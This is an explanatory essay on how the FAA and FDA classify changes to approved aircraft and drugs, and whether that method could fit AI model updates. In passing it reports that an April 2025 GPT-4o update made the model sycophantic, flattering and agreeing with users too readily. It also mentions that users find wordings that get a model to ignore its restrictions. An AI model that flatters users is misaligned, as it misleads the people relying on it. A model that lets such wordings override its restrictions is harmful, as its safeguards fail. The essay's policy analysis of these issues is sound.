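# How aviation and drug regulators classify product changes, and whether the method works for AI model updates

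## What classifying a change decides

Change classification means sorting changes to an approved product into classes. A change's class determines how much the maker must prove again and whether it must wait for permission before selling the changed version. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies changes to aircraft, engines and propellers this way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for medicines.

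The practice is a compromise, and aviation has tried something close to both extremes. Until the early 1940s, as the FAA recounted in the Federal Register (2000), a maker offering an airplane with a different engine had to apply for a new approval. This was workable because the safety standards changed little from year to year. Once the standards began to change quickly, the agency's predecessor required a new approval only for very extensive changes, so manufacturers could transform an old design through a series of small changes without seeking one. By 2000, some airplanes in production had evolved from models approved 25 years earlier, and no rule required their makers to show that they met all the current standards.

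Companies that offer AI models also change their products, often while people are using them. Whether regulators could classify those changes in a similar way depends partly on what a model update consists of and partly on what the classes do in aviation and drug regulation. The effects of the classes vary more than the shared terms "major" and "minor" suggest.

### What an approval covers

An approval covers a product as described. In aviation the approval is a type certificate. To get one, the applicant submits the design with test reports and computations, and the FAA must find that the product meets the applicable standards and, for an aircraft, that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the "type design" as the drawings and specifications that fix the product's configuration,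 plus information on dimensions, materials and processes, certain maintenance limits, and any other data needed to judge later products of the same type by comparison. According to its section *Type certificate*, the certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. Those regulations, each at a stated amendment, form the certification basis. The amendment matters because the FAA keeps revising its standards, so two airplanes that leave their factories on the same day may have met different versions of the same requirement.

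For a drug, the description is in the new drug application (NDA), which covers the formulation, the manufacturing process, the quality tests and the labeling. FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021), a guideline written jointly with regulators and industry from other countries, separates "established conditions", the legally binding information needed to assure quality, from supporting information that the company can change without a filing. The better a company understands how its manufacturing settings affect the product, the fewer settings it has to bind itself to, because it can concentrate on those that matter most.

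Once a binding description of a product exists, any departure from it is a change. How the change is classified determines whom the company must tell, which parts of the original proof it must produce again, and whether it must wait for approval before selling the changed product.

### What the two rules decide

The aviation rule, section 21.101 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), deals mainly with what the company must prove. Every change to a type design needs some form of approval, so the rule does not decide whether approval is needed. For a minor change, one with no appreciable effect on airworthiness, the maker needs a method acceptable to the FAA, which can allow approval before the agency has received any data. For a major change, the CFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* requires the applicant to supply the data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply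 with the applicable requirements.

Section 21.101 determines which edition of the requirements applies to a change. The default is the edition in force on the date of the application. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the applicant may use earlier amendments, though none older than those already in the certificate. Suppose a manufacturer wants to lengthen an airliner that the FAA approved in 1990. The agency's guidance classifies a longer fuselage, with the extra weight and thrust that go with it, as a significant change. The new cabin section and everything it affects, such as handling and emergency evacuation, must then normally meet today's standards. Systems that the change does not affect can remain under the 1990 standards.

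So a change does not reopen the whole certificate. The FAA had to clarify this because its 2000 rule referred to showing that the "changed product" complied. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency replaced those words in 2012 with "change and areas affected by the change" because it had meant applicants to evaluate the change and its effects, not to certify the entire product again. The maker must apply for a new type certificate only if the change is substantial, meaning so extensive that the FAA would need a substantially complete new investigation.

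Much then depends on the affected area, which can be wider than the altered parts. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives the example of an airplane that receives an additional fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit. The existing tanks stay the same, but the addition changes how fuel moves between tanks and how the system measures fuel quantity, so the entire fuel system may become part of the affected area. The test is whether the old evidence is still valid, and where it is, the applicant does not have to prove the point again.

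Under the drug rule, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70), a change's class mainly determines when the FDA can review it. The company must notify the FDA of every change to a condition established in the approval, beyond the variations the approval already allows. Whatever the class, the company must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing any product made that way. Depending on the change's potential to harm the product, the company waits for approval, files a notice and begins distribution after a short interval (or at once, for some listed changes), or describes the change in its next annual report.

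The same words therefore have different consequences in aviation and drug regulation. An aircraft change that the FAA finds "not significant" still needs approval, but the maker may use older standards. A "moderate" drug change can reach patients while the FDA is still reviewing it. Anyone who proposes change classes for AI models has to say what the classes would decide, such as which standards apply or when a change can be released.

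In both systems the company classifies the change first, and the agency can overrule it. An aircraft maker proposes a classification, and the FAA makes the final decision. A drug company picks a reporting category, and the FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) explains that the agency can respond to a 30-day notice by requiring prior approval. If the FDA disapproves a change after the changed product is on the market, it may order the company to stop distributing that product.

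### Changes and discoveries

Both rules apply when somebody declares a change, and new information about an unchanged product does not trigger them. In aviation, the certificate holder or an outside firm that wants to modify the aircraft can declare the change. For drugs, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application*, only the applicant may file the supplement, and it need contain only the information that supports the change.

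Separate rules cover newly discovered problems. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report certain failures, such as an engine or brake failure, after determining that one has occurred. If the FAA then finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other products of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, limit or repair. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. For drugs, the Code's *Other postmarketing reports* gives the company three working days to report contamination or a distributed batch that fails its specification. Under the Code's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA can also propose to withdraw an approval when new clinical experience or "tests by new methods" reveal that the drug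 is not shown to be safe.

The two routes meet when a discovery leads to a change, as it often does. The FAA can require the manufacturer to submit a corrected design for approval, and a drug company that learns of a new hazard can add a warning to its label as soon as the FDA has received the filing. But discoveries and changes are still separate triggers, and this is also true for AI. When users find a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, the model may not have changed since the company tested it months before. In that case there is no update to classify, however good the classification scheme is.

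### What an update to a language model can change

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically, at first using a large body of text. This first stage produces a "base" model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant.

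Further training turns the base model into a product. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes the steps in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses (supervised fine-tuning). It then applies reinforcement learning: the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Reward signals can come from many sources, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Developers who want different behavior at this stage therefore change the examples or the rewards and let training adjust the weights, whereas in ordinary software they could edit the line of code that produces the behavior.

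A model's weights are only one layer of the product a person uses. A company can update any of the layers below without changing the others.

| Layer | What it is | Kinds of update |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Training a new base model; further training on new examples or rewards; substituting a smaller or cheaper model |
| Instructions | The system prompt, a text that the company places ahead of the user's own words, with any stored notes about the user | Rewording, adding or removing an instruction; switching on memory of past conversations |
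| Filters | Separate programs that check requests or responses and can block them | Retraining a filter; making it stricter or looser; adding a forbidden subject |
| Serving software | The code and hardware that run the model | Rounding the weights to save computing; changing how randomly the program picks words; sending some requests to another model; connecting new tools |

Training a model takes substantial computing and preparation, while an engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. When OpenAI corrected a faulty update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

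A model's name is a poor guide to what has changed. Companies commonly offer a model under a general name, such as "GPT-4o", and decide which version that name refers to. Developers who build products on a model can often request a dated snapshot, a version whose name includes a date and whose weights the company promises not to change. A snapshot is similar to a fixed type design, but only for one layer. The filters and serving software may still change, and people who use a chatbot through its website usually cannot choose a snapshot. Aviation has a milder form of this problem, and the FAA warns applicants that keeping or changing a model designation does not determine whether a change is significant.

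### Three claimed differences

AI updates might not fit a scheme built for aircraft and drugs because companies may not announce them, may make them often, and may be unable to predict their effects. Any of these problems could occur without the others. A company might announce a single update a year and still be unable to foresee what it does, or it might change its serving software every week without telling anyone or altering anything a user could notice. A duty to notify would deal with unannounced updates, and quicker procedures might deal with frequent ones, but neither would make an update's effects easier to predict.

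A silent update is one that a company makes without notifying users or changing the model's name. According to Willison, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Patients also rarely know when a drug manufacturer has replaced a piece of equipment, but the FDA knows because the law requires the company to report it. Silent AI updates may therefore reflect missing reporting duties more than anything peculiar to the technology. The evidence on silent updates comes from companies' release notes and from tests in which researchers put the same questions to the same named model over weeks or months. These tests need care because a model can answer one question in several ways by chance, and even a real shift in the answers does not show which layer the company changed.

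The version of GPT-4o inside ChatGPT had five major updates in slightly less than its first year. Whether that is a lot depends on which changes are counted. A drug company's annual report can list a series of minor manufacturing changes, and the FDA guideline sets out a structured approach for frequent ones, under which a company can notify the regulator after making the change. A fair comparison would use update logs and counts of regulatory filings to compare training runs with major changes, and system prompt edits with minor ones. It would also need records of how long proper testing takes, because a 30-day wait would hardly affect a product updated once a year but would prevent weekly updates.

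**Effects that nobody can infer from the change.** This claim challenges classification itself, because whoever classifies a change has to predict from its description which properties it might disturb, and that prediction determines how closely anyone checks. OpenAI's early assessment of the April 2025 update was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. That is one incident, and the explanation is the company's own and provisional. Controlled experiments can provide stronger evidence, because researchers train a model in a narrow, known way and then measure behavior that the training did not target. The claim also compares AI models with aircraft and drugs, so evaluating it requires evidence of aircraft and drug changes whose effects experts misjudged.

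A regulator might try to avoid the prediction by binding a company to what its product does, regardless of how the product works inside. The FDA already allows drug makers something similar. What its guideline calls a performance-based approach binds them mainly to measured outputs of the manufacturing process and only secondarily to its settings. But the company must thoroughly understand how its process affects the product and monitor every relevant attribute that could influence quality. For a language model, it therefore matters how well testers can measure differences between an old version and a new one, including those they had no particular reason to look for.

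## The aviation rule: which standards a changed aircraft must meet

Until 2000, a company that changed an approved aircraft could usually choose to meet either the standards in the aircraft's certificate or those in force when it applied for approval of the change. When the FAA proposed a new rule in 1997, it acknowledged that it had no authority to require the later standards simply to make a product safer. It could require them only if the change was extensive enough to need a new type certificate or involved features that the older standards did not adequately cover.

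The choice mattered more as new designs became more expensive. By 2000, according to the FAA, manufacturers kept transforming old aircraft through small changes partly because highly sophisticated new ones were expensive to develop.

The government had earlier tried to control certain kinds of change by requiring a new certificate for each. According to the FAA, its predecessor let an applicant in the early 1950s convert a popular single-engine, four-passenger airplane to a twin by amending the original certificate. The agency then recognized that the conversion had made the airplane considerably more complex and greatly affected its handling, so it began requiring a new certificate for any change in the number of engines. The rule was easy to apply, but it covered changes that simplified an airplane as well as those that complicated it, and the FAA later granted many exemptions. The predecessor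 agency had a similar requirement for replacing piston engines with turboprops, but dropped it for transport airplanes in 1957 because it impeded conversions that promised to make them safer and more reliable.

The 2000 rule instead made the latest standards the default, except for areas the change does not affect. The FAA argued that updating those areas could be unreasonably costly, and could even reduce safety if the redesign ran into unforeseen problems. A well-understood design with a good service record is supported by evidence that its replacement does not yet have.

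The FAA's 2016 guidance on changed products, Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, breaks the rule into a series of decisions. Applicants do not have to use the circular's method, but those who do must follow all of it.

### Minor, major and substantial changes

The first decision is whether the change is minor or major. Under section 21.93 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Because the definition depends on effects, a change to a small part can be major, and classifying a change already requires predicting what it will do. Some changes that affect noise, emissions or fuel efficiency also fall into separate categories. For example, a voluntary change that may make certain aircraft noisier is an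 "acoustical change", whether it is minor or major.

Minor changes automatically count as not significant. For a major change, the applicant must next check that it is not substantial, because a substantial change needs a new type certificate under section 21.19. Under the FAA's circular, a change is substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies and the methods behind the old findings cannot support an argument that the new product is similar. Its examples for transport airplanes include going from four wing-mounted engines to two, from a high wing to a low one, from an all-metal to an all-composite airplane, and from subsonic to supersonic flight. Going from one engine to two on a helicopter is significant but not substantial.

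Regulators have considered replacing this judgment with numbers. In the 2020 Act that followed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress called for a review of how the FAA sets standards for changed products, and in 2024 the agency set up an advisory committee drawn mainly from manufacturers and other aviation companies. A separate working group of aviation authorities from several countries had drafted criteria for substantial changes, including percentage increases in thrust and weight. The advisory committee concluded in its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) that no single percentage would work, even for products in the same category.

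Its evidence came from past projects. The Piper J-3 Cub's thrust increased by 188 percent under one certificate. A modification to the Grumman AA-5A Cheetah raised its horsepower by 73 percent with no other change to the airframe. Airbus's single-aisle airliners gained about 30 percent in weight and thrust, while their airframes and systems stayed the same apart from a longer fuselage. Regulators had treated none of these changes as substantial. The examples show that a numerical threshold would contradict past practice, but they cannot show that past practice was right.

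The committee preferred to look at several characteristics together. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) gives the example of a helicopter with a different number of main rotor blades, a 40 percent higher maximum takeoff weight, and an integrated avionics system in place of separate instruments. The committee would call this combination substantial, while the FAA's current tables list the new blade count and the new avionics, each on its own, as only significant.

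### What makes a change significant

An applicant can skip the next classification by agreeing to meet the latest standards for the change and the areas it affects. Otherwise it has to group together the proposed changes that depend on one another. A longer fuselage to carry more passengers belongs with the extra weight and thrust it brings. A modern flight deck introduced at the same time is usually a separate change, because the airplane could carry the extra passengers without it. The FAA then decides whether each group is significant.

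A change is automatically significant if it meets any of three criteria. The table defines each criterion, following the FAA's circular, and gives examples for transport airplanes that the FAA adopted jointly with the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities. One change can meet several criteria. For example, a longer cabin alters the general configuration and invalidates assumptions about emergency evacuation.

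| Criterion | What it covers | Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General configuration is not retained | Changes that distinguish the product from other models, for example in performance or in whether major components are interchangeable | Lengthening the cabin; adding a cargo door to the main deck | Slightly lengthening the fuselage by reshaping its nose or tail fairing |
| Principles of construction are not retained | Materials and methods that affect the whole product's strength or operating characteristics | Replacing metal with composite in the primary structure | Machining primary structure as one piece instead of assembling it, if the method is well understood |
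| Assumptions used for certification are no longer valid | The evaluations and decisions that led to approval of the original product's characteristics | Raising design weight or cabin pressurization by more than 10 percent; installing a first automatic landing system | Replacing one integrated avionics system with another |

Whether converting an airplane to fly-by-wire controls is a significant change can depend on the controls it already has. In a fly-by-wire airplane, electronics carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and software determines how the surfaces respond. Converting an airplane's primary controls to fly-by-wire is normally significant because the manufacturer must completely reassess the crew's workload and the airplane's handling and performance. But the FAA notes that completing the conversion may not be significant for airplanes that already have partial fly-by-wire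 systems.

The same is true of cockpit displays. For small airplanes, the FAA considers replacing independent electromechanical instruments with highly integrated, software-intensive electronic displays a significant change. Pilots will get information in a new way, so the manufacturer must reassess their workload and the assumptions behind the original flight deck. Replacing one highly integrated display system with another is not significant if the new system preserves the architecture, the design philosophy, the way pilots interact with the displays, and the assumptions about workload.

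The classification depends mostly on that proviso, because a change can be accurately called a "display replacement" whether it meets all of these conditions or none. To use the lighter class, the manufacturer must already know that the new displays leave the pilots' work largely unchanged. Sometimes the FAA can say from experience whether a change does this. It advises that adding touchscreens typically leaves the original assumptions intact, but that voice-activated controls would likely invalidate them.

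### How earlier changes count

To prevent a manufacturer from dividing a large change into small ones, the FAA requires applicants to include earlier changes whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust, weight or fuselage length. In the FAA's worked example, an applicant proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent. It has already made increases of 4 percent and 3 percent without adopting newer standards, so it must treat the proposal as an increase of approximately 12 percent:

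5% + 4% + 3% = 12%

If each percentage refers to the aircraft's weight at the time, compounding gives a slightly higher total of about 12.5 percent (1.03 × 1.04 × 1.05 ≈ 1.125). Either total is significant for a transport airplane, because the FAA treats any increase in design weight above 10 percent as significant. If the applicant could have presented the 5 percent increase alone, it would have been below that threshold.

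The count starts from the last time the applicant upgraded the standards for the affected area. In another example from the circular, a manufacturer derives model X-200 from the X-100, and the X-300 from the X-200. When it proposes to change the X-300, it finds that one requirement, on how the structure tolerates damage, is still at the amendment used for the X-100, because the FAA had granted an exception for the X-200. The manufacturer must now examine the combined effect of the two earlier redesigns and the new change, and whether a later amendment of that requirement needs to apply.

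Applicants who plan a series of changes must also tell the FAA about the series when they first apply. The agency then judges the intended final product, and it can reopen its decision if it later finds that an application was part of a series.

Adding up works well for weight increases because they are all measured in the same unit. Three successive revisions to a flight deck have no common unit, so the FAA has to judge their combined effect rather than calculate it. Language model updates are more like the flight deck revisions, because a new system prompt and a further round of training have no common unit either.

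### How an untouched part becomes affected

Once a change is classified as significant, the applicant must identify everything it affects. The FAA gives the example of an airplane that gets winglets, the upturned extensions at the ends of some wings. Winglets increase the bending load where the wing meets the fuselage. The wing box, the main load-carrying structure inside the wing, is strong enough to carry the extra load, so the engineers do not alter it. It is still an affected area because it carries more load than before, and the applicant must show again that it meets the structural requirements.

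The affected area can also be only part of a component. If a significant change includes a new fitting for the passenger seats, the seat's structure is affected and must normally meet the latest crash standards. The fabric is unaffected, so the earlier finding that it resists fire still holds.

Manufacturers and regulators have often disagreed about where to draw this boundary. In its 2026 addendum, the FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee proposed that applicants assign every component, function and characteristic to one of four categories: directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. The applicant would have to resolve every undetermined item before the FAA accepts the certification plan. An item would count as affected if the applicant did not investigate it or the investigation was inconclusive.

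If a manufacturer replaces an airplane's wing, the new wing is directly affected, and the part of the fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because it carries different loads. At first, nobody knows how much farther forward and aft the effects extend. To find out, the manufacturer could attach strain gauges along the fuselage and compare their readings in flight with those from the original airplane. The affected area ends where the readings match, so the manufacturer has to keep moving outward until they do.

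This proposal puts the burden of uncertainty on the applicant, which is stricter than asking it to list the effects it expects. It would also stop the applicant from arguing that an area was unaffected because old test data had enough margin to cover the new loads. The applicant could still use those data to show compliance.

The strain-gauge method relies on engineers being able to trace loads through a structure. Other effects spread in less obvious ways. The committee gives the example of replacing one cockpit display. The applicant would have to trace the display's possible failures through the rest of the aircraft, because they could mislead the crew or upset other systems. An applicant who looked only at the hardware might limit the affected area to the display, its bracket and its wiring.

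### When an older standard is enough

Even in an affected area, the applicant may use an earlier standard if the latest one would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. The first exception applies when the product is already about as safe as the latest standard would make it. In an FAA example, an applicant installing winglets has to add a few fasteners to the wing's fuel tanks. The fasteners have sealed caps, which give more protection against lightning than the airplane's original standard required but less than the latest one requires. If the applicant can show that full compliance would not materially improve safety, it may keep the caps, and they become a recorded condition of the approval.

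For the second exception, the applicant compares the extra cost of meeting the new standard with the extra safety it would provide. Two of the FAA's worked examples have different outcomes, although their accident records are fairly similar.

In one, a manufacturer lengthens an airliner by 20 feet and gives it four-wheel landing gear, which changes where debris from the wheels may strike the wing. The manufacturer wants to keep its old fuel tank access covers instead of fitting ones that resist impact and fire. Large jets had suffered two relevant accidents in 200 million departures. The manufacturer expects to build more than 2,000 of the airplanes, each making five flights a day, or about 3.65 million departures a year for a fleet of 2,000. At the historical rate, that fleet would have an accident of this kind about once every 27 years. Better covers would add little cost, and the FAA refuses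 the exception. (An operating rule already required such covers, and the agency also regarded the old type as an unsafe feature, so the applicant's case was weak from the start.)

The other example is a passenger airplane converted to carry freight. Its floor must survive a sudden loss of pressure through a hole in the fuselage. The original design could withstand a hole of 1.1 square feet, and the latest standard calls for 5.74. After reinforcement, the converted airplane can withstand 3.65 square feet in the forward area and 2.65 in the aft. There had been four relevant accidents in 200 million departures. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 airplanes each making two flights a day would have one about every 34 years. Full compliance would require major modifications to the floor beams, and in this example the FAA grants the exception. The expected accident rates in the two examples differ by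 only about a fifth. The decisions differ mostly because of the cost of the remaining improvement and how much the applicant had already done voluntarily.

The comparison works because aviation has records of hundreds of millions of departures and a fairly short list of accident types. Congress still wanted more scrutiny of the results, so in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 it directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before the agency approves an exception for impracticality.

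The FAA can also require a change that is not significant to meet newer standards. For example, an older airplane's original certificate may not require electronics to be protected from lightning or strong radio fields. If a manufacturer adds an electronic air data display to that airplane, the FAA will apply the later protection standards. When the newest rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for that product. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an application to change a transport aircraft lasts five years. An applicant that takes longer must use a later application date, which can make newer standards apply.

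### Changes to software alone

The changed product rule has no separate classes for software. An update that alters nothing physical must go through the same decisions as any other change, beginning with whether it has an appreciable effect on airworthiness. In 2026, the committee proposed making this more explicit by defining a functional change as a change in what a product does, and giving new software versions as an example of a functional change that can occur without a physical one.

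Developers of airborne software commonly follow DO-178C (2011), an industry standard that the FAA accepts as a way to show compliance. When they modify existing software, they carry out a change impact analysis, in which they review the system's safety assessment and work out how new requirements or a new architecture will affect other requirements and components. To find the affected code, they can trace how data and control pass through the program, check its timing, and follow the recorded links between requirements, code and tests. Then they verify the affected parts again, which may include code that nobody edited.

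This applies the idea of the affected area to a program, and it depends on those recorded links. A developer who changes a requirement can find the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Training a language model produces no such record for its weights, so a developer who retrains the model cannot look up which behaviors the changed weights produce and test only those.

Even with good records, examining the code may not show all of a change's effects. The committee considered a small software change that adds a cockpit alert. Its proposed guidance would require the applicant to evaluate the alert together with the rest of the cockpit, because another warning might overload the pilots in an emergency. Tracing the flow of data would not reveal this effect, since it depends partly on how the pilots react.

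### Disputes over the definition of "significant"

Of the three criteria for a significant change, the one about assumptions is the hardest to apply. The circular's examples of the product characteristics behind those assumptions include structure, performance, crashworthiness, maintenance and pilot training, so a major change will often affect at least one of them. In its addendum, the committee reported that people had struggled to apply the definition consistently outside the circular's examples, and that some saw the criterion as a "wild card" for classifying changes as significant.

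The committee's first replacement, in 2024, focused on whether a change introduced new types of hazard, or altered the product so much that the old approach to proving compliance could not be "reused or extrapolated". The international authorities found the wording ambiguous and possibly too restrictive, and disagreed with excluding a change from the significant class on the grounds that the applicant could reuse or extrapolate existing data. The committee believed the authorities had confused extending a test method with extending its results, but it removed the word "extrapolated".

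Under the 2026 version, the assumptions are the operating conditions, configurations, system architectures, behaviors, environments and intended uses under which the applicant demonstrated compliance. A change invalidates them if it introduces or modifies hazards so much that the original approach to compliance is no longer usable, for example because the product needs new test methods.

This criterion is clearer, and it probably covers fewer changes. A change could make an aircraft behave quite differently while the old test methods still work. The manufacturer would have to repeat the tests wherever the change had an effect, but under this criterion it might not have to meet the latest standards. The authorities had raised a related concern that another of the committee's definitions would alter, and perhaps reduce, the number of changes classified as significant. That concern deserves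 some weight because most of the committee's members came from companies that bear the cost of that classification.

A second dispute is whether newer standards should affect the classification at all. The current rule requires the FAA to consider a change in the context of "all related revisions to the applicable regulations". But the agency's circular forbids classifying a change as significant because a later amendment is important. The committee wants to resolve this contradiction by changing the rule so that later amendments no longer affect the classification.

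The authorities take the opposite view. They argue that if regulators have raised a safety standard since the original approval, the assumptions behind that approval may no longer be valid for the area being changed. In their example, a manufacturer redesigns an avionics suite and the way pilots use it, and a newer standard on cockpit alerts may show that the original assumptions were inadequate.

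The committee answered that, in practice under the rule, no later amendment had made a change significant when it would not otherwise have qualified. It warned that authorities would judge an amendment's importance differently. It also pointed out that one important amendment would require the affected area to meet all the other latest standards as well, which could make a modest safety improvement too expensive to attempt. Regulators who consider a new standard urgent can already impose it on existing designs by other means.

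The last two points are persuasive objections to using significance for this purpose, but they do not resolve the authorities' worry that a modest change may still touch an area where engineers have since learned that the old standard was too weak. The committee partly accepted this concern. Its proposed text would let applicants use earlier amendments "unless earlier amendments are determined to be inadequate". The rule before 2000 had a similar safeguard, which the FAA dropped because it expected applicants to use the later standards anyway. According to the committee, many people then took "not significant" to mean that every applicable standard could revert to the old one.

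The proposals had not become law by August 17, 2026. On that date, the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the government's continuously updated online text of section 21.101, still included the sentence about related revisions. The section was last amended in February 2024, before the committee had met. Less than six weeks had passed since the addendum, very little time to make a federal rule.

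The intended logic of the rule and its guidance is unusually clear. An applicant can see why a longer cabin brings in evacuation standards, or why an unaltered wing box needs new calculations. But the circular's tables do not show how accurately people classify real changes, because they list the class a change should receive, not what happened to the aircraft afterward. In 2024 the committee found that gaps in the guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that people had sometimes failed to consider section 21.19 at all. These findings are experienced practitioners' impressions of their own field. Measuring the errors would require following individual changes into service, including those whose effects the people approving them did not fully understand, such as the changes to the Boeing 737 MAX.

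## The drug rule: which manufacturing changes need approval first

The FDA's regulations once required a company to wait for approval before it moved production of a medicine to another factory, however similar the two factories were. The agency began to relax this requirement in 1995, starting with ordinary tablets and capsules, and loosened the regulations themselves in 2004. Most such moves now need only a notice, which the company files 30 days ahead or includes in its next annual report.

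The looser approach grew out of research. According to the Federal Register, the FDA sponsored work in the 1990s at the University of Maryland and other universities on which manufacturing changes affected the performance of ordinary tablets and capsules. It used the results to write guidance on "scale-up and postapproval changes" (SUPAC), which reduced scrutiny of the changes least likely to matter. Congress put this approach into law in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, and the FDA rewrote 21 CFR 314.70 in 2004 to carry it out.

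The Act's provisions are now in the U.S. Code under *Manufacturing changes*. Congress required prior approval for major changes, which include changes that require a clinical study to show equivalence, and changes to a drug's formulation or specifications unless the FDA exempts them. It left the agency to classify most other changes, and the agency can move a type of change from one class to another by issuing guidance instead of a new regulation. Guidance documents are not normally binding, but these are binding where they adjust the classes.

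### Four classes

The FDA classifies a manufacturing change by its potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as these relate to safety or effectiveness. Strength includes how much active ingredient a tablet contains and how evenly it is distributed among tablets. Purity concerns contaminants and breakdown products, and potency includes how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. The potential for harm can be substantial, moderate or minimal, and moderate changes are split into two classes, making four classes in all. The examples below come from the Code of Federal Regulations and the FDA's 2004 guidance.

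| Class | Potential for harm | When distribution may begin | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A new way of synthesizing the active ingredient; a new sterilization method; a looser limit in the finished drug's specification |
| Changes-being-effected-in-30-days supplement | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless it objects | Moving production of an ordinary tablet to another factory; most changes to process settings |
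| Changes-being-effected supplement | Moderate, in categories the FDA has designated | When the FDA receives the filing | Adding a quality test; adding or removing a drying agent in the bottle; strengthening a warning on the label |
| Annual report | Minimal | Once the company has assessed the change | Replacing a machine with one of the same design; tightening a test limit; reshaping a tablet bottle |

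The FDA can classify the same change differently for different drugs. It generally considers new packaging riskier for an injection than for a tablet, because chemicals leach more readily into a liquid and an injection carries them straight into the body.

A change's class can also depend on whether the FDA has reason to trust the factory and the data. Moving tablet production to another factory needs prior approval if that factory has had no satisfactory FDA inspection for that type of operation. Any change to a drug needs prior approval if the FDA is investigating the drug's supporting data because of significant questions about their integrity.

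### Why good test results do not lower the class

The company must assess every manufacturing change, whatever its class, before it distributes the changed drug. It first confirms that the drug still meets its specification, the set of tests and limits in the approved application. Then, where appropriate, it looks for effects that those tests might miss. After a change in the manufacturing process, for example, it may separate the drug into its chemical components to look for new impurities, and test any it finds for toxicity. The company usually compares material from before and after the change to determine whether the two are equivalent.

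Since the company has to run these tests anyway, the results could in principle decide the class. When the FDA proposed its rule in 1999, drug companies asked for this, in the form of a decision tree that would start from a scientific comparison of the drug before and after the change. The FDA answered that the Act bases the class on a change's potential for harm, so a change may need review even if the company's data show no harm.

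The FDA illustrated the risk with extended-release tablets. A company may try to show that the rate at which its tablet dissolves in the laboratory predicts how patients absorb the drug. If it succeeds, it can use the laboratory test instead of human studies when it makes later changes. But the company might think it has shown this when the FDA, looking at the same data, would disagree. If the company did not have to wait for the FDA's view, it could distribute tablets that patients absorb differently from the originals.

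The FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA Questions and Answers* (2001) applies this reasoning to a company whose data show that a change did no harm. The company must still file a supplement rather than report the change in its annual report. The FDA expects most supplements to contain favorable data, and its job is to check whether the data are complete and support the conclusion.

Unfavorable test results, however, can move a change into a stricter class, even though favorable results alone cannot move it into a lighter one. For example, if a process change that normally needs only a 30-day notice causes a new breakdown product to form in the drug, the FDA recommends a prior approval supplement, even if the company's own procedures indicate that the substance is safe.

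Several companies raised a more basic objection. They argued that a system based on potential effects might usually work for finished tablets, but that the actual effect of changing an active ingredient may be clear only from data obtained when the company makes the change. The FDA replied that it had written separate guidance on certain active ingredients, which did not really answer the objection. The 2004 guidance does address much of the problem with a cautious rule. It classifies as major any process change after the last intermediate step in making the active ingredient, and any earlier change that may affect the ingredient's impurities or its physical, chemical or biological properties.

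The FDA takes the same approach when a company buys its active ingredient from a new supplier. The new supplier probably uses different equipment, solvents or chemical reactions, and it may keep the details confidential. A company that does not know enough about both suppliers to describe the differences should file for prior approval. A company that knows both in detail can classify each difference separately and may be able to use a lighter class. Firms that build products on another company's language model often cannot describe the differences between versions, because they seldom know how the developer trained the new version.

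### What happens in 30 days

The FDA says it is unlikely to complete a full review within the 30-day wait. It uses the time to check whether the company supplied the necessary information and chose the right class, since it can still require prior approval. If information is missing, the class stays the same, but the company has to wait until it has supplied the information.

If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the company can start selling the changed drug while the review continues. The FDA aims to finish reviewing such filings within six months for most brand-name drugs, so patients could be taking the changed drug for about five months before the agency decides. If the FDA then disapproves the change, it can stop distribution, which limits the harm from a wrong classification, but only for patients who have not yet taken the drug.

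Some changes can start as soon as the FDA receives the filing because they increase assurance that the drug is what it should be. For example, adding a quality test makes the company more likely to catch a bad batch, so a waiting period would delay a protection. But deleting a test from the finished drug's specification usually needs prior approval.

Companies have an incentive to describe a change as an extra control, because an extra control can start at once. In one of the FDA's questions, a company plans to add a coarse screen to the opening of a blender, which all the ingredients would pass through, and asks whether this counts as a change in controls. The FDA says that the screen is an additional manufacturing step, which needs the 30-day notice. The screen could affect the ingredients, whereas an extra laboratory test would not change the tablets.

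### One tablet, four changes

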